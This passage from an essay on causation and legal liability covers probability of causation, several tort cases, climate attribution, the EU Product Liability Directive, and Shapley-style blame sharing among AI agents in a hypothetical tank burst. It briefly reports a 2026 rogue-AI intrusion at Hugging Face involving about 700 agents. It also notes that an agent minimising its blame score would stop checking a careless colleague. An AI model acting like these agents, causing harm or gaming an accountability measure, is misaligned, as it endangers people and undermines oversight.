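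An investigator can partly check the no-prevention assumption. If the drug never saves anyone, the death rate must be highest when everybody takes it, lowest when nobody does, and in between when people choose. The rates in Mr A's case fit this pattern, at 1.6%, 1.4% and 1.5% respectively. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends the test to cases where the same circumstances can lead to different outcomes. In those cases, the assumption is only that exposure never lowers anyone's chance of harm.

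When harm comes in degrees, such as a leak, a crack and a burst, assuming that the action never prevents harm is not enough to identify the probability that the action was necessary for the harm. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) adds the assumption that the action worsens the outcome by at most one level, which seems hard to defend for an action that can turn a sound tank into a burst one. More data of the same kind won't remove the need for such assumptions, because such probabilities depend on what would happen to the same individual both with and without the exposure, and nobody can observe both (*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, 2026).

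### When nobody knows which party did it

Sometimes a court knows that one of several careless people caused a harm but not which one. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired shotguns in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Each hunter was 50% likely to have caused the injury, just short of the "more likely than not" that the ordinary rule requires. Under that rule, the injured man would have recovered no damages, although one of the two had certainly shot him.

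The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters. Each was liable for the whole loss unless he could show that the pellet was not his, and neither could, so both were liable. Only one of the hunters injured anybody, so the harm was not overdetermined as it was in Kingston. The same rule would suit the tank case if a jammed pipe had stopped one of the two flows, nobody could tell which, and both agents' operators had been careless.

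Shifting the burden of proof to the defendants is harder to justify when there are many possible culprits. About 200 companies had made DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Many years later, it caused cancer in some of their daughters. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. If the court had simply shifted the burden, a handful of companies could have had to pay for the harm caused by all the companies' pills.

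In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), the same court made each company liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills that caused the injury. Together, the companies that Sindell sued had to account for a substantial share of the market. Suppose a company sold 10% of the pills and 1,000 daughters each lost $1 million. It would pay $100,000 in each case, or $100 million in total, which is about equal to the losses its own pills caused.

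Those totals match only because every company's pills carried the same risk. Market share would be a poor guide to the harm done by different AI agents, because one developer's agent might be far more likely than another's to raise a pressure limit.

English courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually decades after exposure. Many victims had worked for several employers who carelessly exposed them to asbestos dust, and doctors could not establish whose dust had caused the cancer. In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that a victim only had to show that an employer had materially increased the risk of the disease.

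In Barker v Corus (2006), the Lords settled how much each employer owed by limiting its liability to its share of the risk. A victim with £200,000 of damages might have had three employers, responsible for 40%, 40% and 20% of the exposure. No single employer is more likely than not to have caused the cancer. If one of the employers responsible for 40% is bankrupt and uninsured, the victim gets £120,000 under Barker.

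Parliament reversed this result for mesothelioma within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, the victim can claim the whole £200,000 from either remaining employer, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Parliament chose to put the lost 40% on careless employers rather than on the dying worker. English courts still apply Barker's proportional rule to some other diseases, including lung cancer.

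### Thresholds, proportions and incentives

The economist Steven Shavell compared these two kinds of rule in *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985). If the chance that a company caused a harm is consistently below the legal threshold, the company never pays and has no financial reason to be careful. If it is consistently above the threshold, the company also pays for harms it did not cause and may spend too much on prevention. Making the company pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm avoids both problems, because its expected payments equal the harm it can be expected to cause.

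With the figures for 1,000 tanks with raised limits, and a loss of $1 million per burst, the rules give these bills:

| | RR = 1.8 | RR = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the raised limits caused | $8 million | $20 million |
| Bill under a more-likely-than-not rule | $0 | $30 million |
| Bill under a proportional rule | $8 million | $20 million |

Suppose a system of checks would remove the added risk. At RR = 1.8, checks that cost $5 million would be worth buying, but an operator who expects to pay nothing has no reason to buy them. At RR = 3, checks that cost $25 million would cost more than the harm they prevent, yet an operator facing a $30 million bill would buy them. The proportional rule leads to the right decision in both cases, assuming the operator can pay and the investigator has estimated RR correctly.

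The usual objection to a proportional rule is that it charges people for harm they did not do. The rule also gets every individual case wrong. At RR = 1.8, each of the 18 owners receives about $444,000, although 8 should get $1 million and the other 10 nothing. The threshold rule misallocates slightly less money in total. It wrongly withholds $8 million, while the proportional rule withholds about $4.4 million from owners who deserve it and pays about $4.4 million to owners who don't.

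This objection isn't very strong for a company like a DES manufacturer, because its payments over hundreds of cases come close to the harm it caused. The objection is much stronger for a single catastrophe. If there is a 44% chance that A's change burst the only tank in dispute, A's operator should owe either everything or nothing, so a 44% payment is wrong either way, and there are no other cases to even out the error.

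One defence is that the operator is paying for the risk it created. In Barker, Lord Hoffmann treated creating a risk as the damage for which an employer was liable. But operators who raised limits and whose tanks didn't burst created the same risk. If operators should be charged for risk, it seems more consistent to charge every operator when it raises a limit, as Chen's insurance premiums would, than to wait for a tank to burst.

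Proportional rules also invite lawsuits over small probabilities. At RR = 1.05, every victim could claim about 5% of the loss, which might not cover the cost of proving the claim. These problems don't matter much when the aim is prevention. At RR = 1.8, raising limits causes 8 extra bursts per 1,000 tanks, so a plant has good reason to stop raising them even though no owner could prove that a raised limit destroyed a particular tank.

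### Climate damage

Climate lawsuits rely on statistical evidence and involve harms with an enormous number of contributors. The climate scientist Myles Allen suggested in 2003 that if global warming had tripled the risk of a flood, those who contributed to the warming could be liable for two-thirds of the damage. The two-thirds comes from the formula for the probability of causation with RR = 3. But the formula only gives the share for warming as a whole, and a claimant has to sue particular emitters.

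Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much individual fossil fuel companies' emissions had cost the world through extreme heat. They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with different settings, then ran it again without one company's carbon dioxide and methane. They used the difference in global temperature to work out how much hotter each region's five hottest days of the year had become, and then how much economic growth each region had lost. They describe removing one company's emissions as a test of but-for causation.

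By this method, Chevron was responsible for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming by 2020. Its emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020. The 111 companies in the study together caused about $28 trillion in such losses.

The but-for test works even with many emitters because it measures the harm as an amount. Losses increase almost in proportion to emissions, by about $834 billion for each additional percentage point of the world total, so each company is a but-for cause of some of the loss. One company's emissions may, however, make no difference to whether a particular flood happens.

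The estimates are less certain for single events. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the estimated effect of Chevron's emissions ranges from a gain of $0.99 billion to a loss of $7.69 billion. The estimates also depend on choices that science can't settle. A company with 5% of global emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion in losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, when a scientific consensus on climate change was forming.

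Callahan and Mankin also attribute to a company the emissions from fuel it sold and its customers burned, and they assume the rest of the oil trade would have been the same without that company. If Chevron had sold no oil, its competitors would probably have sold more. Ignoring this increase is like holding C's flow fixed in the 9:04 version of the tank case. That is reasonable for deciding whether Chevron was an actual cause, but not for predicting what the world would have been like without Chevron.

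Successful claims are still rare. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that no climate lawsuit anywhere had yet led to liability damages. Later that year, a German court came closer than most in Lliuya v RWE.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a lake that melting glaciers are filling. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE. He argued that RWE had produced about 0.38% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions and should pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property from a flood, roughly €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

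The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the risk of flooding would remain even without RWE's emissions, so RWE had not caused it. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed and, in its judgment of 28 May 2025, accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable. On the facts Lliuya alleged, it considered RWE's emissions a necessary condition of the harm, even if other factors had contributed.

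RWE objected that 0.38% was too little to matter. The court replied that the right comparison was with other emitters. A study mentioned by Columbia Law School ranks RWE 42nd among the world's largest carbon producers. The court also held that RWE could have known of the danger since the mid-1960s. SpaceDaily reports that RWE called it an "irreconcilable contradiction" for the state to permit emissions and later impose liability for them. The court said that a permit did not oblige Lliuya to put up with a threat to his house.

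Lliuya lost because he could not prove that the threat was serious enough. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at 1%. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) adds that they expected any such flood to be at most 20 centimetres deep, which would not damage the structure. Lliuya's own expert argued that thawing permafrost was weakening the rock and raised the chance to 10% or even 20%. The court followed its own experts and added that even if it multiplied the chance by two to four, as Lliuya proposed to account for climate change, the result would stay below 5%, which it considered too low.

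The case therefore combined both kinds of rule. Lliuya asked for a proportional payment, but the court applied a threshold to the risk of harm before considering RWE's share. Because the claim failed at that threshold, the court never assessed the science that connects emissions to particular harms, as Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) points out. The court's acceptance of causation is a legal ruling about what a claimant could prove, not a finding that RWE's emissions had endangered the house.

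### The EU's presumption of causation

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software such as AI systems, whether or not they were careless. A claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but when the evidence is weak, courts may presume what she cannot prove.

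Under Article 10(4) of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. She must also show that what she wants the court to presume is likely. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

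How much this helps depends on what "likely" means, and the directive gives no figure. In Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, it could lower the standard of proof considerably. Where courts already require only that a fact be more likely than not, it may change little, unless they decide that 44% counts as likely. The directive lowers the threshold for liability but doesn't reduce damages to match the probability, so by Shavell's argument, a manufacturer that can't rebut the presumption may pay for more harm than its product caused.

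Under the directive, courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that they can require it in an understandable form, even if the company has to compile it specially. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. An AI developer therefore has less to gain from withholding its records.

In the tank case, the directive would help a neighbour injured by the blast but not the plant's owner, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. It also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

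In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have introduced a presumption of causation for fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members argued that the EU already had enough regulation.

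EU countries must put the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. Several countries look likely to be late. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

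A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. If a newly sold AI system injures someone in a country that has missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law, she may have to sue the manufacturer under the old law, which the court must interpret in line with the directive as far as it can.

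## Dividing responsibility among several agents

In Barker v Corus, the court used percentages because nobody knew which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. Investigators may also want percentages when they know all the facts. They may agree that A, the supervisor, B and C all contributed to the burst, and still have to decide how much of it to attribute to each.

### How close each agent came to being decisive

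Chockler and Halpern give an exact formula for the degree of responsibility. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on an agent's action, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

An agent whose action was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1.

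In the tank case, either A or the supervisor could have prevented the burst with nothing else changed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. B's action becomes decisive only after one other change, shutting C's valve, so B has a degree of 1/2, and so does C.

These numbers are not shares, so they can add up to more than 1. They total 3 here, and the six winning voters' numbers total 6. An investigator could turn them into shares by dividing each one by the total, but A's figure would then depend on how many other people were decisive, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out of their measure.

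An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on which facts the model includes. When the tank bursts at 9:04, before C opens its valve, an investigator can hold fixed the fact that C's flow never burst anything. B's action is then decisive without any further change, so B has a degree of 1 and C has 0. Chockler and Halpern find the same dependence in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. Suzy has a degree of 1/2 if the model records only who threw, and 1 if it also records whose rock hit.

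### Sharing out a fixed total

The Shapley value does produce shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and it works equally well for losses. The calculation starts with all four parties behaving safely: A leaves the limit alone, the supervisor halts the plant, and both valves stay shut. The parties then switch, one at a time and in a random order, to what they actually did. The party whose switch bursts the tank is assigned the whole harm for that order. An agent's Shapley value is the average harm assigned to it over all the orders.

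Four parties can switch in 24 orders. A burst needs A, the supervisor and at least one valve, so B completes the set only if A and the supervisor have already switched and C has not. That happens in two orders:

- A, supervisor, B, C
- supervisor, A, B, C

B and C therefore each get a share of 2/24, or 1/12. In the other 20 orders, A or the supervisor completes the set. These two are interchangeable, so each gets 10/24, or 5/12. The four shares add up to 1.

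The general formula gives the same result. With n agents, the weight on an agent's joining a particular set of s others is

s!(n − s − 1)!/n!

Adding A makes the tank burst when A joins the supervisor and B (weight 1/12), the supervisor and C (1/12), or the supervisor, B and C (1/4). These weights again add up to 5/12. The shares would be the same if the investigator started with the actual disaster and corrected one party at a time until the tank survived.

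The two methods disagree because Chockler and Halpern count the fewest changes needed to make an agent decisive, which is one for B, while the Shapley value averages over every order in which the agents could switch. B is decisive only if A and the supervisor have already switched and C has not. This happens in few of those orders, so B's share is a fifth of A's instead of half. A's share is below 1 because the supervisor was indispensable too.

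Dividing a fixed total has an awkward side effect. If the plant had only one feed agent, that agent, A and the supervisor would all be indispensable and would get 1/3 each. With two duplicate feed agents, the pair gets only 1/6 between them, and with n of them the whole group gets

2/((n + 1)(n + 2))

which is 1/66 for ten. An operator could therefore shrink its share of the harm by adding redundant agents, without making the tank any safer. The ten would each have a degree of responsibility of 1/10, so their total would still be 1.

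### Desirable properties that conflict

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare several ways of dividing a loss among agents that make a series of decisions together. The loss is the difference between the best result the group could have expected and the result its actual policies lead it to expect. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does, or how likely it is to do it, in each situation. Triantafyllou and colleagues call an agent's portion "blame", although it takes no account of what the agent knew. They would like a method to have these properties, among others:

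- **Efficiency:** The portions add up to the whole loss.
- **Symmetry:** Agents that contribute equally get equal portions.
- **Invariance:** An agent gets nothing if correcting it would never help, whichever other agents were also corrected.
- **Performance monotonicity:** If the other agents' policies stay the same, an agent doesn't get a larger portion for switching to a policy that does at least as well.

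The Shapley value has the first three properties but not performance monotonicity. Suppose a worker agent can be careful or careless, and a checker agent can check its output or trust it. Checking slows the plant down, so the daily profit is:

| | Checker trusts | Checker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful worker | 10 | 7 |
| Careless worker | 4 | 5 |

If the worker is careless, checking is the checker's better policy. With two agents, the checker's blame, measured by its Shapley value, is half of what it could gain by changing its policy now plus half of what it could gain by changing it after the worker had been corrected. The blame is ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 for a checker that checks and ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 for one that trusts the worker, so an agent that wanted to keep its blame low would stop checking a careless colleague.

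Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation in which one agent could accept a penalty to override another's moves across a grid of hazards. The overriding agent's Shapley value was not at its lowest when it planned with an accurate model of its partner.

They prove that no method has all four properties. The plant that halts only if the supervisor and an engineer both turn their keys shows why. If neither turns a key, efficiency and symmetry require that each gets half of the loss. If the engineer turns her key and the supervisor doesn't, correcting her would never help, so invariance requires that she gets none of it. But the plant keeps running in both cases, so her two policies do equally well, and performance monotonicity requires that her share be the same in both, which contradicts the other three properties.

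Performance monotonicity seems right in the checker's case, but in this example it seems to be the property to give up, because the engineer who turned her key did what she was supposed to. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a weaker version, which compares two policies only if the same agents are pivotal under both. An agent is pivotal if correcting that agent would help in at least some combination with others. The engineer is pivotal when she leaves her key alone but not when she turns it, so the weaker version does not require equal portions.

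Their own method, average participation, has this weaker property. For every possible group of agents, it calculates how much the group could have improved the result and splits that amount equally among the group's pivotal members. It then averages over all the groups. A checker with a careless worker is assigned a loss of about 0.83 for checking and 1.33 for trusting, so trusting correctly receives more of the blame. However, the method can leave some of the loss unassigned. When neither key turns, each person is assigned only 1/6 of the loss, which leaves two-thirds unassigned.

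The paper also considers two simpler methods. An agent's marginal contribution is the improvement it could have made by itself, which is the but-for test expressed as an amount. The Banzhaf index, from the study of voting power, resembles the Shapley value but gives every set of other agents the same weight. Under either method, the agents' shares can add up to more than the whole loss. In one experiment, four agents all chose the wrong action, and at least two had to change for the group to succeed. The Banzhaf index assigns each agent 3/8 of the loss, for a total of 150%.

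If a surviving tank is worth 1 and a burst one 0, and each party would have acted the same way whatever the others did, the methods give these results:

| Method | A | Supervisor | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
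| Average participation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 11/60 | 11/60 | 13/15 |

For compensation, the agents' shares must add up to the amount owed, which favours the Shapley value. Assigning every part of the loss matters less when the aim is to give agents a reason to behave better, and a method that penalises agents for carrying out checks is then a poor choice.

An investigator may also be unsure what an agent's policy was. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty should not increase anyone's blame. They name the requirement after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To meet it, the investigator calculates an agent's share of blame under every policy that fits the evidence and uses the lowest. In their experiments, this method never gave an agent too much blame, while relying on a single best estimate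 typically did. However, the method assigned less total blame as the investigator's uncertainty increased.

### When one agent responds to another

B and C may not act independently. Suppose C copies B, opening its valve only if B's is open. Correcting B would then save the tank, while correcting C would have no effect. The Shapley value assigns 1/3 each to A, B and the supervisor, and nothing to C, so B's share has quadrupled because C copies it.

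Suppose that C is a backup, which opens its valve only if B's stays shut. On day 30, B opens its valve, C does nothing and the tank bursts. If the investigator corrects policies, as Triantafyllou and colleagues did in 2021, she would still have to correct both B and C to save the tank without help from A or the supervisor. The shares therefore go back to 5/12 each for A and the supervisor and 1/12 each for B and C. C is assigned 1/12 of the harm because it would have opened its valve if B had not, even though it never did.

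An investigator who wants to know who burst this tank will probably prefer to look at actions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) do this for single runs in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, and they find that agents' responses complicate attribution there too. In the backup case, changing only B's action wouldn't save the tank, because C would then open its valve. Changing B's action and also keeping C's valve shut would save it. A but-for test for groups therefore treats B opening its valve and C keeping its valve shut as a joint cause, so C is partly responsible for the burst even though it did not open its valve.

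Their solution looks at what each agent knew when it acted. An action can be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined version of events. C would have seen a shut valve instead of an open one, so its restraint can't be part of the cause. It becomes a contingency, a condition under which the investigator tests B's action. This leaves B as the only cause among the feed agents.

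The new definition also requires the cause and the contingency together to be as small as possible, which matters in another of their examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a diner's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the diner dies. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the diner would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, as the assassin would always have picked the other drink. Changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the diner, so under their definition only the assassin's action is a cause.

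An agent can also lower its own score by having a backup plan. For example, an assassin poisons a glass, but would have made an attempt later if he hadn't. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) start from a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that counts this contingency as an extra change, which cuts his degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2. They then leave an agent's own contingencies out of the count, which brings him back to 1. This is clearly better, since preparing a second attempt is no reason for leniency.

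The effect of these corrections was tested in a card game between two teams of two. When the two agents being studied took 12 actions between them, Halpern's definition mislabelled at least two actions as parts of causes in more than half of the games. Correcting the labels and removing unnecessarily large causes changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. The calculations assumed that the investigator knew every agent's policy and every chance event, and they searched all the alternatives, which would be impossible for most real systems.

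The new definition, like Halpern's, clears an agent that copies, so an investigator who wants to stop C from copying dangerous actions has to examine C's policy.

### From shares to payments

Suppose the blast does $12 million of damage to a neighbouring factory, and a court adopts the Shapley shares. A's operator is then responsible for $5 million, the supervisor's employer for $5 million, and the operators of B and C for $1 million each.

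Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. If A's operator is bankrupt, the neighbour recovers $7 million and bears the other $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour can claim the full $12 million from any one of them. If it claims from C's operator, that company can seek contributions of $5 million from the supervisor's employer and $1 million from B's operator. It still bears $6 million, six times its share, unless the law spreads the bankrupt operator's $5 million among the solvent parties.

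The liability rule determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay. Several liability, which Barker adopted, puts that risk on the victim, while joint and several liability, which Parliament imposed for mesothelioma, puts it on the other wrongdoers. The second rule seems fairer to an innocent victim, but it gives claimants a reason to pursue whoever has the most money. A defendant's right to recover contributions from the other wrongdoers softens this. Florida's courts accepted such a right only in 1975, according to the Florida Supreme Court's *YH Investments, Inc. v. Godales*, because they thought it unjust to divide fault between victims and defendants but not among defendants.

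Florida has since moved towards several liability. *Fla. Stat. 768.81*, the state's law on dividing damages for negligence, requires courts to enter judgment against each party according to its percentage of fault. A defendant can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to somebody who isn't in the case, and the victim then can't collect that part from the defendant. Since a change in 2006, defendants in most cases can't deduct what another wrongdoer has already paid to settle, according to *How Settlement Credits Work* (2019) by the law firm Hawkins Parnell & Young.

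Benavides v. Tesla shows how responsibility can be divided between a person and a machine. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

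In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the total verdict as $329 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages against Tesla. The remaining $129 million was compensation. Tesla's 33% of that is $42.57 million, which matches the sum of the awards listed in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the judgment, of $19.47 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee's 67% is $86.43 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs, so for his share they receive only what he agreed to pay. Under joint and several liability, they could have pursued Tesla for his share too.

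Neither causal measure could have produced a split of 67 to 33. If the crash needed both McGee's distraction and a defect in the car, each party has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. The jury presumably gave McGee the larger share because it thought he had behaved worse, which is a judgment about fault. The 70–30 division in March v Stramare probably also reflected a judgment about fault.

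The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups argued in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They said Florida law did not require Tesla to include features that were not yet standard, such as a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive damages limited to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

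### Harms to which no single act makes a difference

Dividing responsibility for a harm becomes much harder when there are so many contributors that no single act seems to matter. In the best-known example, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers each press a button that raises the current through each of a thousand victims by a thousandth of the full amount. Together the presses cause agony, but no victim can feel the effect of any one press, so each torturer can truthfully say that his own made no noticeable difference.

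Parfit thought that each of them still acts wrongly, because his act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To identify the people involved, he suggested looking for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Like AC3 in Halpern's definition, this condition excludes irrelevant additions. In the tank case, the group consists of B and C but not the contractor who painted the tank.

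Neil Feit built a theory of harm on this idea in *Plural Harm* (2015). He keeps the counterfactual comparative account of harm, but allows several events to do harm together when none of them does so alone. B and C therefore harm the factory's owner together, although neither does so individually. This avoids the conclusion that two wrongs do no harm when each was sufficient to cause the damage. But it leaves open what follows for each agent, because B's operator could accept that B and C did harm together and still ask why B should have behaved differently, given what C was going to do.

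Shelly Kagan answers in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that each act has some chance of triggering the whole harm. Suppose the plant has 1,000 small valves, one for each agent, and the tank bursts and does the $12 million of damage once 400 are open. An agent that has no idea how many others will open their valves might consider every number from 0 to 999 equally likely. Its own valve then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the 400th, so opening it does an expected $12,000 of harm, a thousandth of the total. Kagan argues that Parfit's case must work the same way. If no press changed how a victim felt, a thousand presses could not take her from comfort to agony, so some presses must make a difference.

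In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky disputed both steps. Pain may have no sharp boundaries, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If so, there may be no single press that makes the victim worse off. The size of the harm also doesn't always offset the small chance of being decisive. If experience shows that each of the other agents opens its valve independently about 70% of the time, an agent can expect around 700 open valves, give or take 15. The chance that exactly 399 others are open, which would make the agent's own valve decisive, is practically zero. The expected harm of opening one more valve is therefore also practically zero, even though the agents together are sure to burst the tank.

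Nefsky seems right that Kagan's calculation isn't enough on its own, since it fails exactly where a harm is most certain. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she proposes that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. The act helps if, when it is performed, the result might still fail to occur partly because too few people act that way. The same idea applies to harm. When B acted, the tank could still have survived for lack of an open valve, so B helped to burst it. C acted after the burst had become inevitable, so its contribution was superfluous.

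That is a good reason for treating early contributors differently from late ones, but it doesn't determine each agent's share. It could also give each agent an incentive to wait until another agent has made the harm inevitable. For compensation, it seems safer to count C as well, because C's flow was in the tank when the tank burst.

### Many copies of one model

Some harms already have hundreds of contributing agents. About 700 took part in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). When many agents are copies of one model, an investigator can attribute the harm to the policy they share, which she can't do with Parfit's torturers.

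Suppose 100 copies of a model each control a feed valve, all of them open it, and any one flow would burst the tank. No copy passes the but-for test. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/100, and the Shapley value gives all 100 together about 0.02% of the harm. Now let P be 1 if the model's policy is to open a valve in this situation and 0 if it isn't. Every valve follows P, so the equation becomes

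burst = min(L, P, 1 − H)

Setting P to 0 would have kept all 100 valves shut and saved the tank. The policy therefore passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the investigator treats it as one party alongside A and the supervisor, its Shapley value is 1/3.

The plant is the same in both calculations, and only the list of parties has changed, so she needs a reason to count the copies as one. The practical reason here is that a single change to the model would have altered what all of them did. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) instead treats a group as one agent if the assumption that it rationally pursues a goal correctly predicts its behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a learning system has an "actor" that picks the actions a "critic" rates highly, while the critic tries to rate them accurately. Neither part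 aims directly at the reward, but the system as a whole does.

By that criterion, copies of one model need not form a collective agent, because their operators may have given them conflicting instructions. Quite different models might form one if they worked towards a common goal. The distinction matters for attribution. If a hundred copies burst a tank because of one faulty rule, without pursuing a common goal, changing the rule is enough. If the agents are cooperating, correcting some of them may not help, because others could take over their work.

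The main argument for attributing the harm to the policy is that correcting one copy achieves nothing, because the other 99 would still open their valves and a new copy in the same position would too. Kagan's reasoning also applies better to the policy than to a single copy. A copy that expects the others to behave as it does can be fairly sure that its own valve won't change the outcome, but whoever sets the policy decides what all 100 do.

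An investigator could blame "the policy" for almost any harm, because some other policy would have avoided it, such as one that never opens a valve and leaves the plant idle. The finding is informative only if the investigator names an alternative that the developer could realistically have chosen and that would still have done the plant's ordinary work.

The copies may also have acted on different information. If 99 keep their valves shut and one opens its valve after a broken sensor shows low pressure, an investigator should start with the sensor rather than the model. She can test this by giving fresh copies the same instructions, with and without the false reading. If nearly all of them open the valve either way, the fault probably lies in the policy or the instructions, and she can vary the instructions to find out which. If they open it only when given the false reading, she should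 look at the sensor.

A third possibility is that the copies open the valve only rarely, by chance. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. One copy is then fairly safe, but among 100 the chance that at least one opens its valve is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The copy that opened its valve burst the tank, and a developer could reduce the risk by making the policy more reliable. But the developer would have to cut each copy's error rate about a hundredfold to bring the group's risk back down to 1%. The plant's operator could achieve the same reduction by connecting only one copy to the tank, so the operator's decision to connect 100 is also a candidate for the responsible action.

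## Deciding whether an action that caused harm deserves blame

Unlike degrees of responsibility and Shapley values, blame depends on what an agent knew, what it could have foreseen and what it had a duty to do. Causing harm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an action to deserve blame.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a police siege in which the people who caused a death were not the people criticised by the inquest jury. A drunk barrister in London had fired a shotgun out of his window. When he later aimed at the police, three marksmen shot him, and any one of the three wounds could have killed him. The inquest found that the marksmen had fired lawfully, in defence of themselves or others, so they caused his death but were not to blame for it. The jury criticised the police command for not considering whether to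 let his wife or a close friend talk to him, and for giving too little weight to his drunkenness, but decided that these failings had not contributed to the death.

Carelessness and causation also separate in the tank case if the tank bursts at 9:04. C opens its valve a minute later, so it didn't cause the burst, though it may have been as careless as B. Someone awarding compensation can ignore C, but someone trying to prevent another burst can't, because C may act first next time.

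### Blame as expected responsibility

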